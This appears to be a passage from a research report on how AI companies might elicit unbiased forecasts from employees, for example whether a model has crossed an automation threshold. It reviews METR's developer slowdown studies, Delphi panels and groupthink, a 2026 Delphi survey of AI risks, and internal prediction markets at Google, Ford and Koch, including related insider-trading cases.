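The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after weeks of direct experience in the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

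The participants could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. An employee faces the same difficulty when her company asks how much AI has sped up her research.

Optimism may have made the slowdown worse. The developers were free to do any task without AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster than it was.

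The outside experts predicted less accurately than the developers, even though METR gave them detailed information about the study and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but most of the economists were academics. Relying on outsiders would have made the error larger here, because they shared the developers' optimism and knew less about the projects.

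The slowdown itself is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their large, mature projects extremely well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

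METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably discouraged some as well. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Some also ran AI agents in the background while doing other work, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

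The important result for internal forecasts is the gap of about 39 percentage points between what the developers believed afterwards and what METR measured. Nobody knows whether the gap would be as large with newer tools. As of May 2026, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared self-reports and experimental results for the same people. In its survey of technical workers that spring, METR's staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. The gap has become harder to measure because the people who believe most strongly in AI's benefits are the least willing to work without it.

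An employee who overestimates AI's help in this way would be too quick to say that a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This error might partly offset the bias from a financial stake in releasing the model, but no experiment here measured both in the same people.

### From these experiments to forecasts of catastrophe

The experiments give good reason to expect bias from salaried experts with a clear interest in the answer, but they can't show how large that bias would be in forecasts of a rare catastrophe. Nobody can check a single forecast of a catastrophe by measuring again, as a technician could at the same chimney in Gujarat. A company could let outsiders repeat a random sample of the tests behind the forecast, which would expose false test scores but wouldn't reveal whether the company had interpreted accurate scores too reassuringly.

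Such forecasts also leave more to interpretation than a checklist does. Otzipka and Volbert cite work by McAuliff and Arter, who found that experts favoured the side that hired them particularly when the evidence was ambiguous. This suggests that the bias could be larger for catastrophes, but none of these experiments asked anyone for the probability of a rare event. A rating scale would hardly separate one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand, a difference that could determine whether a company releases a model.

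It is also unclear whether years of salary and loyalty bias people more than a short laboratory experiment does. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman varied how they paid the advisers in one experiment and how well advisers knew their clients in another, and neither made a significant difference to the bias. But with only 56 advisers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a real difference. Their participants also faced no lawsuits or damage to their careers if they were wrong, and such risks might make professionals more careful.

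The direction of the bias may not be the same in AI companies either. A seller's adviser knows that a high valuation helps her client, whereas an AI company's employee can have motives for both high and low estimates.

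## Experiments on expert panels: Delphi and groupthink

The auditors and advisers in these experiments mostly gave their judgements alone. A company that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold will usually consult several people, and may let them discuss it. Discussion can spread useful information, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the whole group. The Delphi method is meant to let people share information with less pressure to agree. Panel members answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and get feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, traces it to work that he and Olaf Helmer did in 1953 at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force.

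### A Delphi exercise, round by round

Suppose a company asks seven employees how many months it will be until a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. A facilitator sends each of them a questionnaire, and they answer without knowing who else is on the panel. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the panelists' unsigned reasons. Everyone answers again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

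| Panelist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| E | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| F | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| G | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| **Median** | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| **Middle half** | 8 to 24 | 10 to 20 | 12 to 16 |

The range of the middle half narrows from 16 months to 4, while the median moves by only one month. Panelist G can still disagree at the end, and does, because the facilitator reports the median and doesn't need consensus. In a meeting, the others might have pressed her until she gave in.

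Suppose a model can do the job after 5 months. The median was 9 months too late in round 1 and still 8 months too late in round 3. Panelist A was only a month off at first, but she raised her estimate to 10 months in response to the feedback. Someone who saw only the last column would think the panel was fairly sure the answer was about a year, and wouldn't know that anyone had said 4 months.

### What anonymity removes and what it leaves

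Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubt and converge on one view. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in the early 1970s. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes such groups as caring more about cohesion than accuracy, and gives the Bay of Pigs, a failed US-backed invasion of Cuba, as an example. Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group under stress, especially if the leader made a preference known, the members had similar backgrounds and the group consulted no outsiders.

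Anonymity limits the leader's influence fairly well. A junior researcher can estimate 4 months without openly contradicting the head of her team, and someone who talks a lot gets no extra weight, because each answer counts once in the median. The protection is weaker in a small company. If only one person on the panel has run a particular test, her colleagues will recognize her argument without seeing her name.

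Anonymity doesn't make the panelists any less alike. Seven employees with the same training may all rely on the same assumption about how models improve. They also have the same employer and read the same internal memos, and those who own shares in the company still have a financial interest when they answer anonymously. These problems affect round 1, before anyone has seen feedback.

A facilitator who works for the company can add another bias. According to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' forecasting textbook, panelists depend on the facilitator to pass on important information because they never meet. She may also word the questions, choose the panel and decide when to stop. She can shift the median without saying anything false if, for example, she passes on a comment that the model gets lost in long projects but leaves out one that nobody has tried it with the new scaffolding.

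Panelists can feel pressure to conform even when the facilitator is neutral. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology literature and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi. They warn that a panelist's confidence may reflect status more than expertise. In a laboratory experiment described in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people influenced each other substantially even though they saw only a summary of the group's answers.

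### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

RAND ran a large set of experiments in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, which they couldn't know but could estimate. Between rounds, they usually saw only the median and quartiles of the group's answers. The range of answers narrowed with each round, and the median improved more often than it got worse, though the gains were small.

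Two of the experiments compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. In one, two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 23 people went through a round of anonymous feedback, which improved the median on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. They then talked in groups of two or three, which improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8.

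Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell that was closer to a company's problem because the participants had to forecast. Graduate students, some with business experience, predicted 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that could use any method on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. These are too few cases to explain the difference.

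In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted results across studies. Delphi did better than the simple average of answers people had given separately in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

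These counts favour Delphi over an unstructured meeting, but they don't show how much accuracy a company would gain. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, for example in how expert the panelists are. The students at RAND had no stake in the number of telephones in Africa, so their results can't show whether Delphi reduces the bias of people who have a stake in what they're estimating.

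Earlier reviewers were more critical. Woudenberg (1991) found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and concluded that panelists reached consensus mainly because of pressure to conform to the group statistics. Rowe, Wright and Bolger argued in *Delphi* (1991) that the feedback in typical exercises was too poor for panelists to learn much from each other. In their view, this cancelled out any small benefit from avoiding the problems of open discussion.

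### Do panelists follow the majority or the better informed?

Delphi improves a group's answer only if panelists who are far from the truth tend to move more than those who are close to it. Dalkey found some evidence that they do. How much the students on his panels changed their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median. The students didn't know the correct answers, but those with better information may have been more reluctant to give up a good answer.

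According to Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) later found that feedback improved accuracy compared with no feedback, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. But an average improvement can hide many cases in which a majority led a well-informed panelist to a worse estimate. Bolger and Wright conclude that consensus appears to strongly influence panelists.

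To examine this influence, Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future, then showed them between 6 and 18 answers, with reasons, collected earlier from other people. Two thirds of these answers always contradicted the participant's own, whether or not the participant was right.

Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers. Their confidence in their first answer made no significant difference to whether they changed it. The size of the simulated group affected how often people changed their answers, but not how much their accuracy improved. A company therefore can't assume that a bigger panel will lead people to make better revisions.

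People with a stake in the outcome may also be the slowest to revise their opinions. In a Delphi exercise on farming and forestry policy, panelists who represented interest groups changed their opinions on farming measures less than other panelists did. If the same happened on an AI company's panel, the answers would tend to converge on the view of those with the most to gain.

### Why experiments on social influence disagree

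Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each person made five estimates per question. On some questions they saw the average of their group's answers, on others they saw every answer, and on the rest they saw neither. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of estimates and made participants more confident, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

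This surprised Gürçay and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment with students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each of the three conditions had between 92 and 96 participants, who answered 16 questions twice. In one condition, they worked alone. In the other two, they answered privately, discussed the question for 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, and answered privately again. Participants earned money for their own accuracy in one of these two conditions and for their group's accuracy in the other.

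People who worked alone were no more accurate the second time on any question. People who discussed the questions improved significantly on 12 of the 16, whichever way they were paid. In the groups with collective pay, answers also moved significantly closer together on 14 questions, so on at least two questions people agreed more without becoming significantly more accurate.

Part of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from what they measured. Lorenz and colleagues looked at the accuracy of the group's combined answer, while the Pennsylvania figures are for individuals' errors. Individual errors can shrink even if the combined answer doesn't improve. For example, if everyone on a panel moves halfway to the panel's average, the variance of the estimates falls to a quarter while the average stays the same.

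In the example of the two panels estimating the length of a twelve-month project, the five outsiders averaged 12 months with a variance of 18, and the five employees averaged 9 months with a variance of 0.4. If feedback moved each member halfway to their panel's average, the mean squared error of a typical outsider would fall from 18 to 4.5. The outsiders would look far more accurate individually, though their panel as a whole had learned nothing. The feedback would hardly help the employees, whose error would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1, because nearly all of it is a bias they share. At RAND, Dalkey also found that individual scores improved much more than group medians.

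Another likely reason is that people in the Pennsylvania experiment could explain their estimates. Someone who learns only that the median is 14 months doesn't know whether the others have better evidence. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Best in which a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. In their own experiment, paying people for the group's accuracy made little difference.

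The result also depends on who changes their mind. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that a person's second answer is a weighted average of her first answer and the group's median:

second answer = *w* × first answer + (1 − *w*) × median.

Here *w* is her confidence, measured as the share of the group she expects to do worse than her. Suppose three people answer 20, 40 and 90, and the truth is 20. The person who answered 40 is at the median, so she doesn't change her answer.

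| | Second answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | (first answers: 20, 40, 90) | 50 | 40 |
| The person at 20 is confident (*w* = 0.9), the person at 90 is not (*w* = 0.2) | 22, 40, 50 | 37 | 40 |
| The person at 90 is confident (*w* = 0.9), the person at 20 is not (*w* = 0.2) | 36, 40, 85 | 54 | 40 |

The answers move closer together in both cases, but the mean improves only if the accurate person is the stubborn one. The median doesn't change in either case, because nobody who follows this formula crosses it. Medians did move in RAND's experiments, so people don't follow the formula exactly. Bolger and colleagues also found no clear link between confidence and holding firm.

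Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) tested group estimates in online networks, where people could see the answers only of those they were connected to. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's estimates became more accurate even as opinions converged, because people with more accurate first answers tended to revise less. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's opinion, which made it more likely to end up further from the truth.

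A company panel can resemble either network. If seven employees exchange unsigned estimates, they have roughly equal influence. But if they have all just read the chief scientist's assessment of the model, she is the centre of the network even when she isn't on the panel.

### Why convergence is not evidence of truth

When people who haven't consulted each other give similar answers, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In RAND's experiments, the spread of first-round answers to a question had a correlation of only 0.26 with the error of the group's median. Dalkey also found that the groups' errors were larger than random scatter could explain, so people must have shared some biases.

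Agreement after feedback is even weaker evidence, because the procedure tends to produce it whatever the truth is. In the seven-person example, panelists B and F both moved towards the median, and they could have done so without learning anything about AI. Dropouts can also make a panel look nearly unanimous. If panelist G had left before round 3, the answers would have ranged from 10 to 16 months instead of from 10 to 36.

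Convergence can also make a biased panel more persuasive because, as Bolger and colleagues point out, the apparent consensus may increase confidence in the result. A risk report could reduce this problem by giving the first-round answers alongside the final ones, so that readers can see how much the panelists disagreed before the feedback.

### Comparing internal and external panels

Most Delphi experiments use panels of people with similar jobs or no jobs, so they can't show what difference an employer makes. In *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, Förster and von der Gracht (2014) compared panels of a company's own people with panels of outsiders. Researchers had been debating which group a company should consult for long-term planning. The study examined the panelists' written comments as well as their numerical answers.

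The insider and outsider panels' evaluations showed several significant differences. The study concluded that companies should consult insiders and outsiders differently depending on the strategic purpose. This is direct evidence that the choice of panel can change the result of a Delphi exercise, even when both panels follow the same kind of procedure.

But without known outcomes, a difference between the panels doesn't show which was more accurate. Employees might rate a development as more likely because they want it to happen, or because they know about a project unknown to outsiders. The employer may not be the cause, since insiders and outsiders can also differ in profession, seniority and knowledge of the industry. Murrie and Boccaccini could rule out such explanations by randomly assigning forensic experts to a side, but researchers can't randomly assign people to work for a company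 for ten years.

Hussler and colleagues (2011) compared experts with laypeople in a French exercise on the future of nuclear energy. Bolger and colleagues cite this work for the idea that a wider range of perspectives may produce more accurate and plausible group judgements. In their own experiment, however, showing people more varied reasons had no significant overall effect on how often they changed their minds.

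A company might put employees and outsiders on one panel to gain the advantages of both, but the employees can dominate the median simply because they agree with each other. In the project example, the employees said 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 months, and the outsiders said 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. The median of all ten answers is 9, the same as the employees' own median, although the project took 12 months. If a facilitator sent this figure back to the panel, the outsiders who said 12 or more would feel pressure to lower their estimates. Separate medians, 9 for the employees and 12 for the outsiders, would have shown the company that the two groups disagreed.

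### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They invited people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (about 20%) took part. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

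The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and mostly rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They also rated which groups were most vulnerable to each risk and which were most responsible for dealing with it.

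The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, along with unsigned comments and an AI-written summary. They could check the summary against the original comments. Some argued back, including one who wrote that the other experts were overlooking how often users deliberately prompt AI to produce toxic content. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easier to leave them unchanged.

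Fifty-eight people dropped out, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. On average, experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities if companies and governments took no new measures, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10% without new measures.

The experts agreed most where their ratings were extreme. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly, according to the main text; a supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%. Among the groups with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

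These figures measure how close the answers were, not how much closer the feedback had brought them. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus standard for the probabilities of harm, and they report that after three rounds of feedback experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, the question that matters most for a safety framework.

The study also can't show whether employees of AI companies see less risk than other people. Only nine participants worked for a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models, while 102 worked at universities. The results combine participants from all employers. Even if the nine participants' results had been reported separately, one or two people with unusual views could have greatly changed their average.

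The high probabilities may partly reflect who took part. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. An external panel can therefore have its own selection bias, which in this study would probably have raised the estimates.

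### Discussion with a private final estimate

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines the exchange of arguments in a meeting with the private answers of a Delphi exercise. Each panel member first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The members then see each other's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to explain their evidence and resolve different interpretations of the question. Afterwards, each member privately gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically without requiring the panel to agree.

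On the three-month question, the discussion might reveal that two employees understood "replace" differently. A plain Delphi median would combine their answers to two different questions. After the discussion, both can answer the same question, and neither has to tell the group whether she changed her mind. Employees have less protection when the company questions dissenters individually, as Anthropic did after one of its staff surveys, because the employer then knows who disagreed.

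The Pennsylvania experiment followed nearly the same sequence of private estimate, discussion and private estimate, so its results give some support to the design. But its participants were students with an interest in being right. Moore and colleagues found that advisers were biased even when they gave their estimates privately and could earn money for accuracy, so a private final estimate won't remove a bias that employees sincerely hold.

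A company could make the protocol more useful by including outsiders who have seen the same internal evidence, and by having someone from outside lead the discussion. It should collect first estimates before the employees and outsiders meet, and report each group's estimates separately. Readers can then see whether either group moved towards the other, and what argument persuaded it.

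## Prediction markets run inside companies

In a company prediction market, an employee who thinks her colleagues are too optimistic can bet against them, and she gains if she is right. A Delphi median, by contrast, gives every panelist the same weight, however well informed she is. Dozens of companies have tried prediction markets, and at three of them researchers compared the forecasts of more than 2,000 employees with the outcomes.

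### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays one unit of play money if a product launches by the end of the quarter and nothing if it doesn't. An employee who thinks an on-time launch has a 55% chance expects the contract to pay 0.55 on average, so she expects to gain by buying below that price and selling above it. Her purchases push the price up. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, point out that the price is a reliable guide to the probability only to the extent that the market is efficient.

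At Google, employees traded with each other in a play currency called Goobles. An employee could exchange one Gooble for a set of contracts, one for each possible answer, and only the contract for the correct answer would pay one Gooble. To bet against an on-time launch, she sold the "yes" contract and kept the "no".

With only fifty traders, there may be nobody on the other side when an employee wants to trade. Ford and Koch Industries therefore used software that always offers a price and adjusts it by a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson. If a yes-or-no question starts at 50%, the price after traders have bought a net *x* "yes" contracts is

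*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*/*b*)).

The company chooses *b*, which determines how much trading it takes to move the price. If *b* is 100, an employee who buys 20 contracts pays about 10.5 units and moves the price from 50% to 55%. The company can lose at most *b* × ln 2 on the question, which is about 69 units in this example.

The price can differ from what most traders believe. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, traders all have the same budget and spend it on whichever side looks profitable to them. The price then settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 10%, nine in ten traders would think the true chance was lower than that.

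### The markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed trading at Google, Ford and Koch, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. The version they published in 2015 doesn't name Koch.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
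| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | Hand-picked staff |
| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's markets mostly concerned its own quarterly goals, such as whether Gmail would include chat by the end of the quarter or how many users it would have. About a third of the questions were for fun, including one on the quality of a Star Wars film. Google turned play money into raffle tickets, so a trader's chance of a prize rose in proportion to her winnings. A prize for the top trader alone would have encouraged traders to bet on unlikely outcomes.

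Ford ran two kinds of market. In one, a contract paid in proportion to a vehicle's sales in a given week. In the other, employees bet on whether a proposed feature, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from a focus group. Koch's markets were almost entirely about events outside the company, including unemployment, elections and the price of spandex in China.

### Accuracy compared with the companies' own forecasts

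Ford already employed an expert to forecast the weekly sales figures it needed for ordering parts and planning production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each of these forecasts with the market's prices just before the forecast's release. Google and Koch had no official forecasts, so for those companies they used the ranges that a knowledgeable employee had chosen when setting up each question. For example, the Gmail product manager might divide the possible numbers of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and the middle of the third range would serve as the manager's forecast.

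| Market | Compared with | Reduction in mean squared error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Official expert forecast | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges chosen by an employee | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures in several ranges | Ranges chosen by an employee | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures above or below a line | Line chosen by an employee | 9% | 0.002 |

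Ford's reduction, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz give as 25% in the text, is the most interesting because the market was compared with a forecast that the company took seriously. Its *p*-value of 0.104 means that if the market and the expert were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually want a *p*-value below 0.05, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. It is based on 78 forecasts, for six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and sales of different vehicles in the same week probably rose and fell together.

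The expert's forecast was still useful. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts to predict sales, the best-fitting weights were 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the expert. Most traders couldn't see the official forecast, so each source probably contained information the other lacked.

The results for Google and Koch are statistically stronger, but an employee who picks ranges for a staff market may put less work into it than a professional forecaster would. All these comparisons suggest that a market can combine employees' knowledge well, but both forecasts in each comparison were internal, so they can't show whether outsiders would have done better.

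Smaller trials at other companies had similar results. Yagudin and colleagues quote a summary that describes two of them. In Chen and Plott (2002), a market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's usual methods. In Ortner (1998), prices in a market at Siemens implied that a software project would definitely miss its deadline, while the company's planning tools suggested it could still be on time. Each market had roughly 20 to 60 traders, who used real money that the company topped up. The Siemens case proves little, because anyone who expects every software project to be late would also have been right.

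Gillen, Plott and Shum (2013) studied sales forecasting at Intel on a scale closer to Ford's, with 46 combinations of product and period.

Prices at Google and Koch were fairly well calibrated, though Google's traders somewhat overpriced favourites. In Google's two-outcome markets, a contract priced at 70% paid off about 65% of the time. Manski's model predicts the opposite error, overpriced long shots.

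Ford's feature markets were much worse. The average trade was priced 11 points too high, and features with mixed support among employees apparently never attracted enough interest from the focus groups. These employees may have been too optimistic about what customers wanted, or may have preferred buying contracts to selling them. Betting on a feature's success always meant buying, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't separate the two explanations.

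### Google's optimism bias

Traders in Google's internal prediction markets overpriced outcomes that were good for Google. On average, contracts on the best outcome for the company were priced about 10 percentage points too high, and contracts on the worst outcome about 10 points too low. The bias was larger on questions with only two possible outcomes. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that trades in contracts on the better of the two outcomes had an average price of 46% but paid off only about 20% of the time.

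The size and direction of the bias depended on the subject.

| Subject of Google's markets | Overpricing of the best outcome, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 24 |
| Product quality | 9 (not statistically significant) |
| Demand for products | 4 (not statistically significant) |
| News from outside the company | −11 |

Google's employees were most optimistic about finishing projects, the outcome they could control most. They were too pessimistic about outside news. Koch's traders, who bet almost entirely on outside events, showed no general optimism bias, and the sample was large enough to rule out a bias as large as Google's.

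Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress management, since Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website. But deliberate exaggeration doesn't easily explain why optimism followed the share price. After a 2% rise in Google's shares, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 points more than usual the next day, and the effect disappeared a day later. If the shares had risen because of good news about the projects, the effect should have lasted. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think the optimism reflected employees' mood.

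The optimistic bias shrank as the markets continued. Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted a straight line to the two and a half years of trading. The line starts with the best outcome overpriced by 21 points and ends with it underpriced by about 8. They interpret this as the bias essentially disappearing, not as a new bias towards pessimism.

Google's markets improved over many quarters, as traders saw how earlier questions turned out, but they didn't improve as trading on a single question went on. The first few trades showed almost no optimism, but between the 101st and 200th trades the best outcome was overpriced by 16 points. Only 46 of the 157 markets in this comparison got that far, and those may have been the ones people were most hopeful about. Still, a company that opens one market before one release can't count on heavy trading to correct the price.

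### Who was optimistic, and who bet against them

Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimistic outcomes, and they continued to profit. Only about 36% of Google's traders in a given quarter returned the next quarter, and those who had lost were the most likely to stop. The market therefore became more accurate partly because weaker forecasters left, which can't happen in a survey that counts every employee's answer equally.

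New employees were more optimistic than people who had been at Google longer. Most of the new employees had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken the company's goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet only 65% of the time.

People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. The friends' trades showed a significant optimistic bias. The estimated bias for project members was almost as large, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Together, the two groups neither made nor lost money consistently, so being close to a project gave them no clear advantage.

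The better forecasters at Google knew the company well but were less likely to be defending a project of their own. Software engineers at headquarters who had been at Google for some time were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. An AI company could similarly ask for forecasts from engineers who use a model every day but did not build it. This might help less than it did at Google, because a late Gmail feature mattered little to engineers on other teams, while safeguards that delay a major model could affect the value of every employee's shares.

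Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who sat close together traded alike. The similarity was strongest between people who shared an office and weakened with distance along the same floor. Employees on different floors of a building traded no more alike than employees in different cities. Google's US staff moved offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could check how their trading changed with their neighbours and rule out that the similarity arose only because similar people chose to sit together.

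A market with a thousand traders can therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Google's traders were also more likely than their colleagues to be programmers and to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker.

### Why companies gave up their markets

Despite these results, most companies soon stopped using their markets. Yagudin and colleagues, who reviewed the subject for the lending company Upstart, are much more confident of this fact than of any explanation for it. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics did, and Google's ended after its main supporters left.

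Running a market also takes work, because someone has to write questions that employees know something about, that managers are unsure about and that will have a clear answer. The benefits can be hard to see, since managers may not notice if their decisions become 20% better. Sales and scheduling software has improved since the early trials, so a market now has stronger competition.

Hanson offers a political explanation, arguing that markets embarrass people by removing their excuses. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after its prices pointed to problems with a project. One of those projects later failed very publicly, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz can't name it, so nobody else can check the story.

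The managers may have had other reasons, such as already knowing about the problems and not wanting to discourage the staff. A price can also be inside information that affects the company's shares, and Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A price on whether a company's most important AI model is too dangerous to release would raise the same concern.

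Google's management sometimes took bad news better. For six quarters, the company failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. Another executive joked to staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the job and filled the position that quarter.

Yagudin and colleagues advised Upstart against adopting an internal market, except in limited cases such as forecasting the wider economy. They also think academics have oversold the idea. Cowgill, who researched Google's markets, was an insider who had helped create them several years before he became an economist. Google later started another internal market, but Yagudin and colleagues give no results for it.

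### AI company employees on public markets

Employees can also bet on public websites such as Polymarket. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used confidential data to place bets on Polymarket in late 2025, risking about $2.75 million and making about $1.2 million in profit.

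The bets concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, not its AI models. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo bet that the singer D4vd would be the year's most searched person when market odds of this were close to zero (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). He also allegedly bet hundreds of thousands of dollars that better-known people, including Donald Trump and Pope Leo XIV, would not come first (Fortune, 2026). Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees.

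The charges against Spagnuolo are still allegations. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss them in September, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to another Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The Information also reported the dismissal. OpenAI hasn't said what the employee bet on, so it is unclear whether the information concerned a model.

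Bets on model releases have also looked suspicious. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Nobody has shown that the owners worked for OpenAI. They could have followed rumours or been lucky, and journalists are more likely to notice winning accounts than losing ones.

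If the allegations against Spagnuolo are true, they show that private information can be worth a great deal, but that information was about a fact Google already had on file. An employee who knows a planned release date has a similar advantage. But nobody inside the company knows yet whether a model will cause a disaster.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction market companies have encouraged people with inside information to trade, arguing that their bets make prices more informative. Dismissals and prosecutions will probably discourage such trading. Outsiders also can't tell from a public price whether anyone with inside knowledge has traded.

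### From quarterly deadlines to catastrophes

Google settled its questions by the end of each quarter. Ford's sales markets settled weekly, and most of Koch's monthly. Traders could soon see their mistakes, and less successful traders at Google and Ford tended to stop trading. For most of its duration, a market on whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years would neither show traders their mistakes nor weed out the less successful ones.

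Even if a question about a rare event were settled, the outcome would reveal little about whether the traders' estimate was accurate. If traders put the chance at 1% and the true chance is 2%, a company would need the outcomes of several hundred similar questions to detect the error reliably.

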